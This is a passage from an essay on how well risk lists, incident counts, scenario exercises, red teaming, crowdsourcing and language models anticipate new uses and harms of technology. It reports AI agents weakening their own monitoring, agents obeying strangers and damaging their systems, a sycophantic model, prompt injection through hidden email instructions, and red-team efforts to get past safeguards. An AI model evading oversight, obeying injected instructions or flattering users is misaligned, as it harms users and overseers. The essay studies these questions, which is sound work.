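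The records usually don't show how much damage an incident did. A fraud that costs a company $25 million and a fake video that fools nobody each count once. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded somebody to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

A high share of incidents is therefore good evidence that a harm exists and attracts attention, but much weaker evidence of how common or serious it is. A low share is even weaker evidence of how common or serious a harm is, particularly if the harm develops slowly or people conceal it.

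### Security experts and 6,639 incidents

Security specialists have a ranked list of risks, which makes their priorities easier to compare with incidents. OWASP's list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models relies on a vote by practitioners. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes how two of the project's leaders checked that vote against incidents.

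About 29 practitioners scored the importance of 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson then used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents under the same 20 headings. They estimated how often the models had mislabelled or missed incidents, corrected the counts for those errors, and ranked the risks by frequency.

They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

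$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each divide 15 risks into a top, middle and bottom five. By chance, they would put about 5 of the 15 in the same group. If they match on 7, kappa is (7 − 5)/(15 − 5), or 0.2. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted version, which gives more weight to larger disagreements.

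Their kappa was also 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anywhere from slightly worse than chance to moderately good. The interval is wide partly because they could measure only 17 of the 20 risks, and partly because most risks could plausibly occupy any of ten or more places in the incident ranking.

Five risks differed most between the rankings.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank | Lambros and Wilson's explanation |
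|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | Companies defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | Harm databases contain many deepfakes, which experts may not see as a weakness in a language model |
| Planting false information in an assistant's stored memory | 4 | 16 | Too new to have left many public incidents |
| Attacks through the interfaces that connect models to tools | 7 | 16 | Too new to have left many public incidents |
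| Use of a language model as a weapon | 17 | 8 | The definition is broad and takes in deepfakes and disinformation |

Good defences are a reasonable explanation for the prompt injection figures, but the same figures would fit a risk that experts had overrated. Figures on blocked attacks would help to distinguish the two, as would a comparison of well-defended and poorly defended systems. The claim that two of the risks are too new to have caused many incidents is easier to check. If it is right, incidents involving those risks should become more common over the next few years.

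The explanation for the last risk doesn't fit the numbers well. The models classified 863 incidents under it, but only 342 of all 6,639 incidents came from AIAAIC, the source that covers deepfakes and similar harms. At least 521 of the 863 must therefore have come from databases of software flaws, whose entries are mostly technical advisories, and many of these were probably misclassified.

The labels were often unreliable. Only 13% of the incidents that the models put under one heading belonged there, compared with 93% for the best two headings. The project's author alone checked 1,200 incidents by hand and overruled the models' consensus on 553. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that a second reviewer would make the results more trustworthy.

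The practitioners had also voted on importance, while incident counts measure frequency. A rare attack that exposes a bank's customer records can matter more than a hundred trivial ones, so the two rankings could disagree even if both were correct.

Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the experts' ranking robust. They had four language models relabel the hand-checked incidents, and none produced a significantly more accurate incident ranking than the original classifier. This is some evidence that the incident ranking doesn't depend heavily on the choice of model, although they had already used three of the four to sort the incidents. It doesn't show that the experts were right, because the relabeling didn't test their votes. It also makes the classifier a slightly less likely explanation for the weak agreement between the two rankings.

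### Why sorting hides omissions

Sorting incidents into fixed categories can reveal that experts have given a risk too much or too little weight. If they rank misinformation thirteenth but it comes second among incidents, the difference should be investigated. But when every incident must be assigned to a category on the list, coverage, as defined in the first section, is 100% regardless of what the incidents are.

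Weidinger and colleagues' list of 21 risks did not include prompt injection. Suppose somebody had used the list to sort incidents in 2023, and in one incident a hidden instruction in an email made an assistant send private files to a stranger. They would probably have filed this under leaks of private information. The share of privacy incidents would have risen slightly, but the results would not have shown that criminals had a new kind of attack.

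Rao and colleagues inadvertently showed how large this effect can be by sorting the developers' risks twice. In one set of categories, 37% of the risks were technical failures and 44% were biased or toxic output. The other set, based on Weidinger and colleagues' work, had no category for technical failures. Many of them went under bias and toxicity instead, which rose to more than 62%. The students in the car experiment similarly gave the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. Anyone who saw only the second set of results would have concluded that developers worried even more about bias.

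In the OWASP analysis, the human reviewer found that about 38% of the 1,200 checked incidents belonged under none of the 20 headings. The classifier behind the 2026 ranking never used the label "out of scope", so it put them all under a heading. Elsewhere in the analysis, Lambros and Wilson write that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope, which is hard to reconcile with the classifier never using that label. One of the four models in the relabelling test identified about half of the out-of-scope incidents.

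Even a perfectly accurate "out of scope" label would not have measured how many risks OWASP's experts overlooked. Lambros and Wilson's examples include biased hiring tools and facial recognition errors, which are real harms but not weaknesses in language models. OWASP's list was about such weaknesses, so its experts hadn't overlooked these harms.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing whether earlier researchers had missed any harms, because they allowed themselves to revise their categories. They started with harms from earlier research and found one that was missing, which they called "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped accepting submissions online. Earlier researchers had named nearly all of the 41 harms on the final list.

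This result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much people foresaw. Much of the earlier research appeared after the incidents had begun, and some of it drew on incident reports. The two coders also knew the existing categories before they started reading, which may have made new harms harder to notice. And the one new harm resembles a risk described in the GPT-3 paper of 2020, which warned that people might use the model to abuse legal and government procedures. Whether flooding a magazine with stories is a different kind of harm from flooding a government office with forms depends, again, on how finely we divide harms into categories.

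### What a test for omission would need

A fair test would start with a list published before the incidents occurred. Coders who had not seen the list would then describe in plain terms who did what in each incident, with which system, and who suffered. They would group similar incidents before anyone compared the groups with the list.

The comparison would need to distinguish unmatched incidents that fell outside the list's subject, such as a facial recognition error in a study of language models, from those the list should have included but didn't. The researchers would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding when a match was close enough. They could ask whether a company that had prepared for the listed risk would have had a defence against the incident. Two people should apply the rule independently, so that others could see how often they disagreed.

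Suppose the coders described 300 incidents in this way and found that 30 were outside the list's subject. If 27 of the remaining 270 matched nothing on the list, 10% of the relevant incidents would be missing from it. Twenty of those 27 might be cases of a single new fraud, which the next list should include. The other seven might be unrelated to one another, and could be used in a Good-Turing estimate of how much else remained unseen.

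The result would still depend on the quality of the record. A use that nobody has noticed can't appear as an unmatched incident, so the researchers would also want customer complaints, police reports and companies' own logs. They would need to choose these sources without looking for the listed risks. Lambros and Wilson compiled much of their collection by searching vulnerability databases for words related to AI, which could miss incidents described without those words.

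### How a new risk gets onto a list

Organisations that maintain lists of AI risks have procedures for adding new ones, but somebody usually has to name a risk before the procedure can begin. For its 2026 list, OWASP's working group considered the ten risks from 2025, six new ones and four narrower ones. It merged the narrower risks into broader entries and left out all six new ones, so the 2026 edition covers the same ten risks, with some changes in order.

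OWASP (2026) advertises the list as drawing on thousands of real incidents, but Lambros and Wilson describe a blended ranking in which the experts' vote had three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. They defend this weighting because incident data are noisy and arrive too late for new threats. That is a good reason to trust experts about emerging risks. Yet the working group left out two of those risks, the poisoning of stored memory and attacks through tool interfaces, which the practitioners had ranked fourth and seventh. One possible reason is that OWASP (2025) had already released a separate top ten for AI agents, where such attacks may fit better.

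Prompt injection stayed first in the ranking, as in both earlier editions, even though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted few recorded cases. When the working group merges a narrow risk into a broad one, it adds the narrow risk's incidents to the broad risk's total, so a reader of the ranking can't tell whether a new kind of attack caused the increase.

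OpenAI uses explicit criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To become a "tracked category", for which OpenAI tests its models and prepares safeguards, a risk must meet five conditions:

- Somebody can identify a plausible way for AI to cause the harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant ability.
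- The harm would be severe.
- People could not already cause it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Only three categories qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI classed five others, including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, as "research categories", which it studies and can promote later. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

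These conditions help OpenAI concentrate on a few extreme dangers, but they make it hard to include a use that has only just appeared, because somebody must already understand how it could cause a catastrophe and have a way to test for it. The last condition also excludes many slow harms, which incident records tend to miss as well. OpenAI addresses some of these harms elsewhere, such as by studying how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

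One danger on the waiting list did later materialise. In October 2026, about 18 months after listing the undermining of safeguards, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened their own monitoring. By then the company was already planning to revise its approach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, said that OpenAI needed something broader than the current framework, and cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face and signs that its next model had dangerous hacking abilities.

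OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", or categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified. The 2025 version describes a general risk assessment that draws on OpenAI's own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. It also notes that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred, and no incident record could justify those safeguards.

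Regulation can lead a company to cover risks that its own criteria exclude. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. A year later, in May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet regulatory obligations in Europe and California. That document covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which overlaps with persuasion.

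## Do scenario exercises and red teaming reveal uses that were not on the list?

Organisations can try to lengthen their lists of possible uses by writing scenarios, paying testers to attack a product, or asking the public or a language model for ideas. These methods produce plenty of ideas, but it is harder to show that they add anything important that was missing before. To show this, a researcher would have to record what a group already expected, run the exercise, count the categories it added, and then wait to see which of them mattered. Nobody appears to have done all of this for uses of a technology, so the evidence comes from case histories and from studies that take one or two of these steps.

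### Shell and the oil shock

A scenario exercise produces several detailed futures instead of one forecast. Herman Kahn, co-author of the list of a hundred innovations, promoted the method in the 1960s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous. Pierre Wack directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explains that the planners started with a "surprise-free" scenario that continued what managers already expected, because managers tend to reject a set of futures if they recognise nothing in it. The planners then added scenarios that varied the main uncertainties.

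Next, the planners looked for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict trouble in Benares several days later. Finally, they studied how the most important governments and companies would behave.

Shell's early scenarios added very little. Wack's team at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, to get four scenarios. Wack concluded that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious strategies. In 1971 Shell's central planners wrote four more. One assumed that the existing trend would continue, another that oil-producing governments would triple the tax they took, a third that economic growth would be weak, and the fourth that demand would shift to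 coal and nuclear power. Senior managers saw no way to use them.

Studying the oil producers was more productive. The planners calculated that Iran's reserves would start to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, and concluded that Iran would then have a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher production. They worked this out by asking what Iran would want, which they had not done when they only varied numbers.

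In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, and Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. According to Shell (2013), its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

Other accounts are less flattering. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that in January 1971 Shell's planners apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Even in January 1973, the highest price in any scenario was $6.15, in one called "Energy Crisis". A year later the official price of Gulf oil was $11.65. In May 1973 the planners did warn of a threat to the industrialised world, though they described their scenario as "an extreme assumption".

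*How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) calls Shell's first scenarios prescient but says the company ignored them because a small group in London had written them without involving enough senior managers. It credits one scenario with anticipating the tripling of oil prices after the war. Wack describes that scenario more modestly, as the tripling of a tax, triggered by a renegotiation due in 1975. Madureira examined whether anyone could have seen the shock coming, and names Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and the American James Akins as three men who had guessed it. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on the scenario archives, refers to the "mythologization" of the method. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence outsiders, and passed the first ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from oil producers.

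So the planners probably saw that a supply crisis was possible, but there is much less evidence that Shell prepared for it. The clearest example of Shell acting on a scenario is its 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, which Jefferson traces to the scenario about coal and nuclear power. Shell got out in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

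An oil shock is also not a new use of technology. Shell's work on solar power is closer to the question. In January 1977 its planners judged solar panels the most likely competitor to nuclear power and coal, suggested that their cost might fall by 90% between 1985 and 2000, and expected no major impact before the first decades of this century. The forecast was impressive, but solar panels already powered satellites, so the planners had assessed a known technology well rather than found one missing from the list.

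Schoemaker and Phadnis mention that Shell, like many others, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review replies to this kind of criticism that Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". If that is right, neither the Berlin Wall nor the oil shock is evidence for or against the method.

### A 2021 story about 2026

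A more recent scenario named specific uses and gave dates, so people can score it. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described the next five years of AI more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote a history of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were entirely right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that was entirely right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. Most of the predictions were about things like model size and hype. The grader had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, and Wise found the same difference in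 American predictions from 1890 to 1940.

The table covers only the uses and draws on *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo reviewed the essay.

| Use described in 2021 | Outcome by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants that shop online or build a website on request | In use | Success |
| Chatbots that many people treat as friends | Widespread | Success, though already common in China |
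| Asking chatbots about their feelings and opinions | Widespread | Success |
| Staging temptations to see whether a model will behave treacherously | Frequent in safety research by 2025 | Success |
| Playing the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Roughly achieved in 2022, three years early | Success, wrong date |
| Companions that play video games with their users | Had not caught on | Misweighting (too high) |
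| Tailored political propaganda on a vast scale | Apparently much less than expected | Probable misweighting (too high) |
| Separate internets for rival political camps in the West | Did not develop | Misweighting (too high) |

Five successes out of eight is a hit rate of about 63%, although dividing the uses differently would change that figure. Kokotajlo is also unsure about propaganda, since the people who run such campaigns don't publish their results.

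Most of the successes were not new ideas. Kokotajlo wrote that people were already dreaming of general-purpose assistants, and learned the day after publishing that chatbots in China had 10 million active users. The passage on chatbots' feelings is the best candidate for an idea that came from the exercise itself. It describes users questioning chatbots about themselves, companies adjusting the answers, and a shared story emerging about what chatbots want. Kokotajlo told Collier, "I only thought to ask the question once I had written this scenario". He is reporting directly that writing a scenario led him to a new idea, but this is one person's recollection, and we can't know whether an hour spent listing uses would have done the same.

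The story's coverage was lower than its hit rate. It doesn't mention fraud, hacking, student cheating or sexual deepfakes, and it includes programming only through the website builder. It does predict that people will be doing "all the things people in 2021 dreamed about doing with GPT-3", but that category is too broad to help anyone prepare. However, Kokotajlo was not trying to list every misuse, and some of the omitted uses already existed.

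Kokotajlo's mistaken forecast about video games shows that a scenario can be easy to write and seem plausible even when its author hasn't estimated the costs. He had reasoned that developers could easily train a model to play. He later realised that processing the images would be very expensive and would bring in little extra revenue, which a rough calculation would have shown.

Hindsight also affects the essay's reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, including the propaganda. Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop on such stories, and nobody seems to have graded the other participants' stories in the same way. A fair test of the method would include the forgotten stories too.

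### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes experiments from the early 1990s on the futures of Canada and Japan. Experts and educated people who specialised in other subjects judged how likely various outcomes were over the next five and ten years. For Canada, the outcomes included Quebec's secession and the survival of the existing federation. Some participants then had to imagine in detail how each outcome could come about and judge the probabilities again.

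Imagining an outcome made it seem more likely. This was true even of competing outcomes, so the probabilities given to a complete set of alternatives added up to more than 100%, which is impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and a 25% chance that it breaks up. After picturing several ways each could happen, the expert might say 85% and 45%, a total of 130%. Dividing both by 1.3 brings the total back to 100%, but the estimated chance of a breakup has risen from 25% to about 35%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

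Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Readers who find every step convincing may not notice how much less likely the whole story is than any single step.

Tetlock called open-minded people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the book, but scenarios inflated their estimates more, perhaps because hedgehogs quickly dismissed any story that did not fit their theory.

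This is the opposite of the mistake in the car experiment, where people neglected unlisted causes. A scenario exercise may therefore help people notice possibilities they had missed but lead them to overestimate how likely those possibilities are. In the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock later helped run, the scenario training encouraged people to think of new futures but also warned them against assigning probabilities that add up to more than one.

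That check doesn't work for most forecasts of use, because uses don't exclude one another. People can dictate letters to a phonograph and also play music on it, so a forecaster can give each use a 90% chance without contradiction, which makes an inflated estimate much harder to notice. One solution is to forecast something with a fixed total. If a forecaster has to divide up the hours owners will spend with the machine, giving more hours to music leaves fewer for dictation.

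### Attacks that officials had imagined

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), often cited as a warning about lack of imagination, listed imagination among the government's failures, alongside policy, capabilities and management. But it also described several officials who had imagined something like the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards a target in Washington. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration, which was responsible for airline security, included a "suicide hijacking operation" in a short list of scenarios. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Planners of a military exercise about a war in Korea also considered a scenario in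 which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject.

The analysts' judgement was a misweighting and not an omission. They had assumed that hijackers would want what earlier hijackers had wanted.

The Commission recommended making the exercise of imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, part of government. It said that after working out how a surprise attack might happen, officials should identify signs that someone is preparing one, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defences against the most dangerous possibilities. It found that the government's counterterrorism analysts had not taken these steps for aircraft used as weapons. The 1999 scenario still anticipated the attack by the standard of the first section, since an airline could have acted on it by strengthening cockpit doors,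 but no one with the authority to order such measures did so.

This failure looks simpler in hindsight than it was. Officials had imagined many other attacks that never happened, and they could not have defended against them all. Companies face a milder version of this problem. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe senior managers at an American transport company who had lively discussions about scenarios for electric trucks but were reluctant to present them to top executives because they feared the scenarios would seem too speculative.

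### Red teaming with and without a checklist

Red teaming starts with a working system. A developer recruits testers, gives them access, tells them what to look for and records what they make the system do. The instructions strongly affect what testers can discover. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes a further step, in which the developer turns the testers' findings into automated tests.

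Some exercises set fixed targets. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic report that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. None found a single method that worked for all ten. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues describe a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Such results help developers judge how well a defence works. But participants could not add questions or scenarios, so the exercises added detail within known categories.

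Other exercises are more open-ended. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. It asked them to explore the model's abilities, look for new risks and test its safeguards. They found that the model would occasionally start imitating the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as an example of a newly discovered risk. It was a new way for a product to fail, though people had already used imitated voices for fraud.

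*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had no fixed list of targets. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had long-term memory and email accounts and could run commands on a computer. Some researchers behaved like ordinary users and others like attackers. The paper describes eleven cases, in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information and damaged the systems they were running on. Several of these were familiar, because security researchers had warned since 2022 that models might follow strangers' instructions. One less familiar problem was that agents passed unsafe practices to other agents. The study did not compare its findings with an earlier list, so we can't say how many were new.

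Microsoft's team has tested a larger range of systems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues argue that red teamers can look for unfamiliar harms, whereas standard safety tests measure harms already defined. That is a good argument for open-ended testing. But two of the paper's main examples, automated scams and a chatbot's replies to a user in distress, concern dangers that earlier assessments had listed.

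The choice of testers also limits what they find. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that more than 50 experts tested the model, and that the way OpenAI recruited them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. A larger group isn't necessarily much more varied. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected nearly 39,000 attacks from 324 members of the public, but about 50 people produced roughly 80% of them.

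Testers also have different goals from users. Their job is to make the system misbehave, so they are well placed to find failures and deliberate abuse, but less likely to find a use that people gradually adopt because it meets a need. Someone who tests a chatbot for an afternoon can't become dependent on it over six months. A company can also misjudge what testers notice, as OpenAI did before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

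Developers could estimate how much their testers have missed by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams test the same system without communicating. If team A finds $n_A$ kinds of problem, team B finds $n_B$, and $m$ kinds appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m}$$

Suppose team A finds 20 kinds of problem, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of the problems on team A's list, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different kinds between them, so about five remain. This works only if the teams search independently. Two groups of security engineers will tend to find the same problems, which makes the overlap $m$ too large and the estimate too low. Pairing security engineers with social workers might work better.

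### Scenarios written by the public

In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine the effects of algorithms that governments use to make decisions. The participants raised a wide range of issues.

In *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content producers to write short scenarios about generative AI and the news, then compared the harms each group expected. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), they asked 106 Americans for short fictional stories about the good or bad effects of personal chatbots. The expected effects varied with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI, which suggests that recruiting different people can change what ends up on the list.

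A varied group can still overlook the same effects. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, point out that such participants are likely to report the effects that matter in their own country. Many people had already used chatbots when they wrote about them, so some stories may have described the present. None of these three studies appears to have checked whether the expected effects later occurred.

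### Uses suggested by language models

A language model can produce a hundred possible uses in minutes. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) tested how good such a list would be in *ExploreGen*, using facial recognition as the example. They gave GPT-4 a list of 46 areas of life, from education to farming, because without it the model would have kept to the best-known uses. For each use, GPT-4 had to state the area, the purpose, the ability involved, who would operate the system and whose faces it would examine, and then classify the use as existing, upcoming or unlikely.

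GPT-4 produced 138 uses and marked eight as unlikely, such as detecting plant diseases by facial recognition. Twenty-five people who develop AI or check that it complies with the law helped assess the results, and the majority judged the other 130 realistic. Herdel and colleagues also found 75 uses in 97 published articles, and GPT-4's list covered 72 of those uses (96%). They matched the lists loosely, so a general use could count as a match for a more specific one.

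This is good coverage of what people had already written about, and GPT-4 had probably learned from much of that writing. Finding new uses is a harder test. Herdel and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of three million papers and found no discussion of 16 of GPT-4's uses, including checking the identity of remote workers, controlling access to protected natural areas and identifying illegal loggers. A border agency might find such a list useful, but if we describe the uses more broadly, nearly all 16 are the same familiar one, recognising a person or checking an identity, in different places. Herdel and colleagues also think the uses had probably appeared in news reports or on social media.

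The participants often hadn't come across these uses at work, so professionals could learn something new from the list. But 91 of the 130 realistic uses (70%) already existed, so only 39 could count as forecasts.

One of the three published uses that GPT-4 missed was smart glasses that show the wearer the names and social media activity of people they meet. In October 2024 two Harvard students demonstrated glasses that could identify strangers on the street. GPT-4 had listed many access gates but no such glasses, which would affect anyone who walks past the wearer.

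A longer list also did not ensure that people judged its entries well. ExploreGen classed 55% of the 138 uses as high-risk or prohibited under the EU's AI Act. Developers who had not seen those labels rated most of the uses only slightly or moderately risky for society.

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested whether language models could name harms. They collected 17,590 news articles that mentioned negative effects of AI, from 266 outlets in 30 countries, and used software to help sort the harms into ten categories. They then gave four models descriptions of 514 cases, with the harms left out, and asked for one negative effect of each technology. GPT-4 and a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, worked from instructions alone, while GPT-3 and Mistral-7B had received extra training on harms from the news articles.

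Nearly all of GPT-4's answers were very plausible, but they missed two of the ten categories: the difficulty of telling AI-made content from real content, and the safety of autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. About a quarter of its answers concerned economic harm, compared with a tenth of the harms in the news. Answers from the two models trained on news covered all ten categories, though some didn't name a harm at all.

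GPT-4 may have missed the two categories partly because the researchers asked it for only one harm per case. Such a question tends to draw the most obvious answer, and the two categories together made up only about 3% of the test cases. GPT-4 might have covered them if the researchers had asked for ten harms per case. It is also unsurprising that the models with extra training did better, since their training data and the categories came from the same collection of news. They had learned what journalists already worried about, and the categories did not include the loss of human agency, which earlier research on AI harms had identified.

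Allaham and Diakopoulos also prompted the models to list possible harms of the study itself. The researchers had already considered bias and overreliance. GPT-4's output added that using such tools might weaken public trust in government, and Mistral-7B's added that the tools might invent harms with no basis in reality.

High ratings don't show that an idea will work in practice. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. But when the model produced 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out some of the ideas. The ratings of the model's ideas then fell much more than those of the human ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared. These were research projects, not uses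 of a product, and newer models are much more capable, but the results still show why somebody has to follow up the ideas after rating them.

Researchers have also begun to test models on open-ended forecasting questions, which are harder than yes-or-no questions because the model has to produce an answer rather than choose one. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used software to turn news reports into thousands of questions with short answers, such as the name of a person or place. They trained a small model on these questions, and it matched much larger models when tested on events from May to August 2025. But the software wrote each question from a report of what had happened, so the model did not have to work out which questions were worth asking.

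To test whether a model can anticipate new uses, researchers would have to ask it for a list, publish the list unchanged and grade it years later against a record compiled by someone else. Herdel and colleagues have already done the first part by publishing GPT-4's list in 2024. Anyone could now check how many of its 39 upcoming uses have come about and which unlisted uses of facial recognition have appeared.

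## Does watching early users work better than imagining later ones?

An organisation that can't imagine a new use in advance may still notice it while only a few people have adopted it. Researchers predicted the future of network mail very well once they had been sending it for a few years. Nobody seems to have compared listing uses in advance with watching early users of the same technology to see which finds the important uses sooner. The nearest thing to such a test comes from product development at 3M, an American manufacturer. For AI, the evidence comes mainly from studies of what people type into chatbots.

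### Lead users at 3M

In 1986 Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described what he called lead users, people who have a need months or years before most of the market does and would gain a lot from a solution. Since nobody sells one yet, they often build their own. Lawrence Roberts, who wrote a program to manage his email when few people had email, fits the description. Lead users aren't simply early buyers, who may use a new product exactly as its maker intended.

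A company that follows von Hippel's method picks a trend, asks experts who is furthest ahead of it, and follows their recommendations from person to person. It also looks for people in other fields who face a harsher version of the same problem. For example, a 3M team that wanted cheaper ways to prevent surgical infections consulted vets, whose patients are covered in hair and don't wash. The company then invites the most useful people to develop ideas with its own staff.

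*Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development* (Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, 2002) compared five ideas that 3M had funded after using the lead-user method with 42 that the same divisions had funded after using conventional methods. The average lead-user idea had projected sales of $146 million in its fifth year, against $18 million for the average conventional idea, so the five together were projected to sell about as much as the other 42. All five were expected to start a major new product line, compared with one of the 42. Staff rated the newness of the customers' needs at 8.3 out of 10 for the lead-user ideas and 5.3 for the others.

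The obvious weakness is that the sales figures were forecasts by 3M's staff, and people who have just finished an exciting project may be too hopeful about it. To account for the whole difference, they would have had to overestimate sales of the lead-user ideas about eightfold relative to the others, which seems unlikely but possible for products that didn't exist yet. Five ideas is also a very small sample, 3M did not assign teams to methods at random, and the comparison leaves out ideas the company declined to fund. Von Hippel was one of the five researchers, and another worked at 3M. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, wrote that many researchers had cited the study but none seemed to have reviewed it thoroughly.

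The 3M study is decent evidence that lead users help a company find promising products, but weaker evidence that they reveal uses the company's own staff would have missed. The method is also little help with misuse, because lead users such as the first people to use a chatbot for fraud won't come to a workshop.

### Grouping conversations without preset categories

Chatbot companies have another way to find such people, because their servers hold records of what users ask for. Reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive, so Anthropic built a system called Clio in which AI models do most of the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* how it works:

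1. A model summarises each conversation by answering a question such as "What task is the user asking for?" and leaves out private details. Software also records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups. It starts with a set of central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats.
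3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The system arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree. They can colour it by other facts, such as how often Claude, Anthropic's model, refused a request.

Analysts don't have to list the categories in advance, but they do have to choose the question in the first step. If they ask about tasks, they will get groups of tasks, and may not learn that many of the users were lonely.

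To protect privacy, Clio also drops any group with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions and deletes those that contain private information. In a test of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions. Outside researchers have since challenged these protections in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's.

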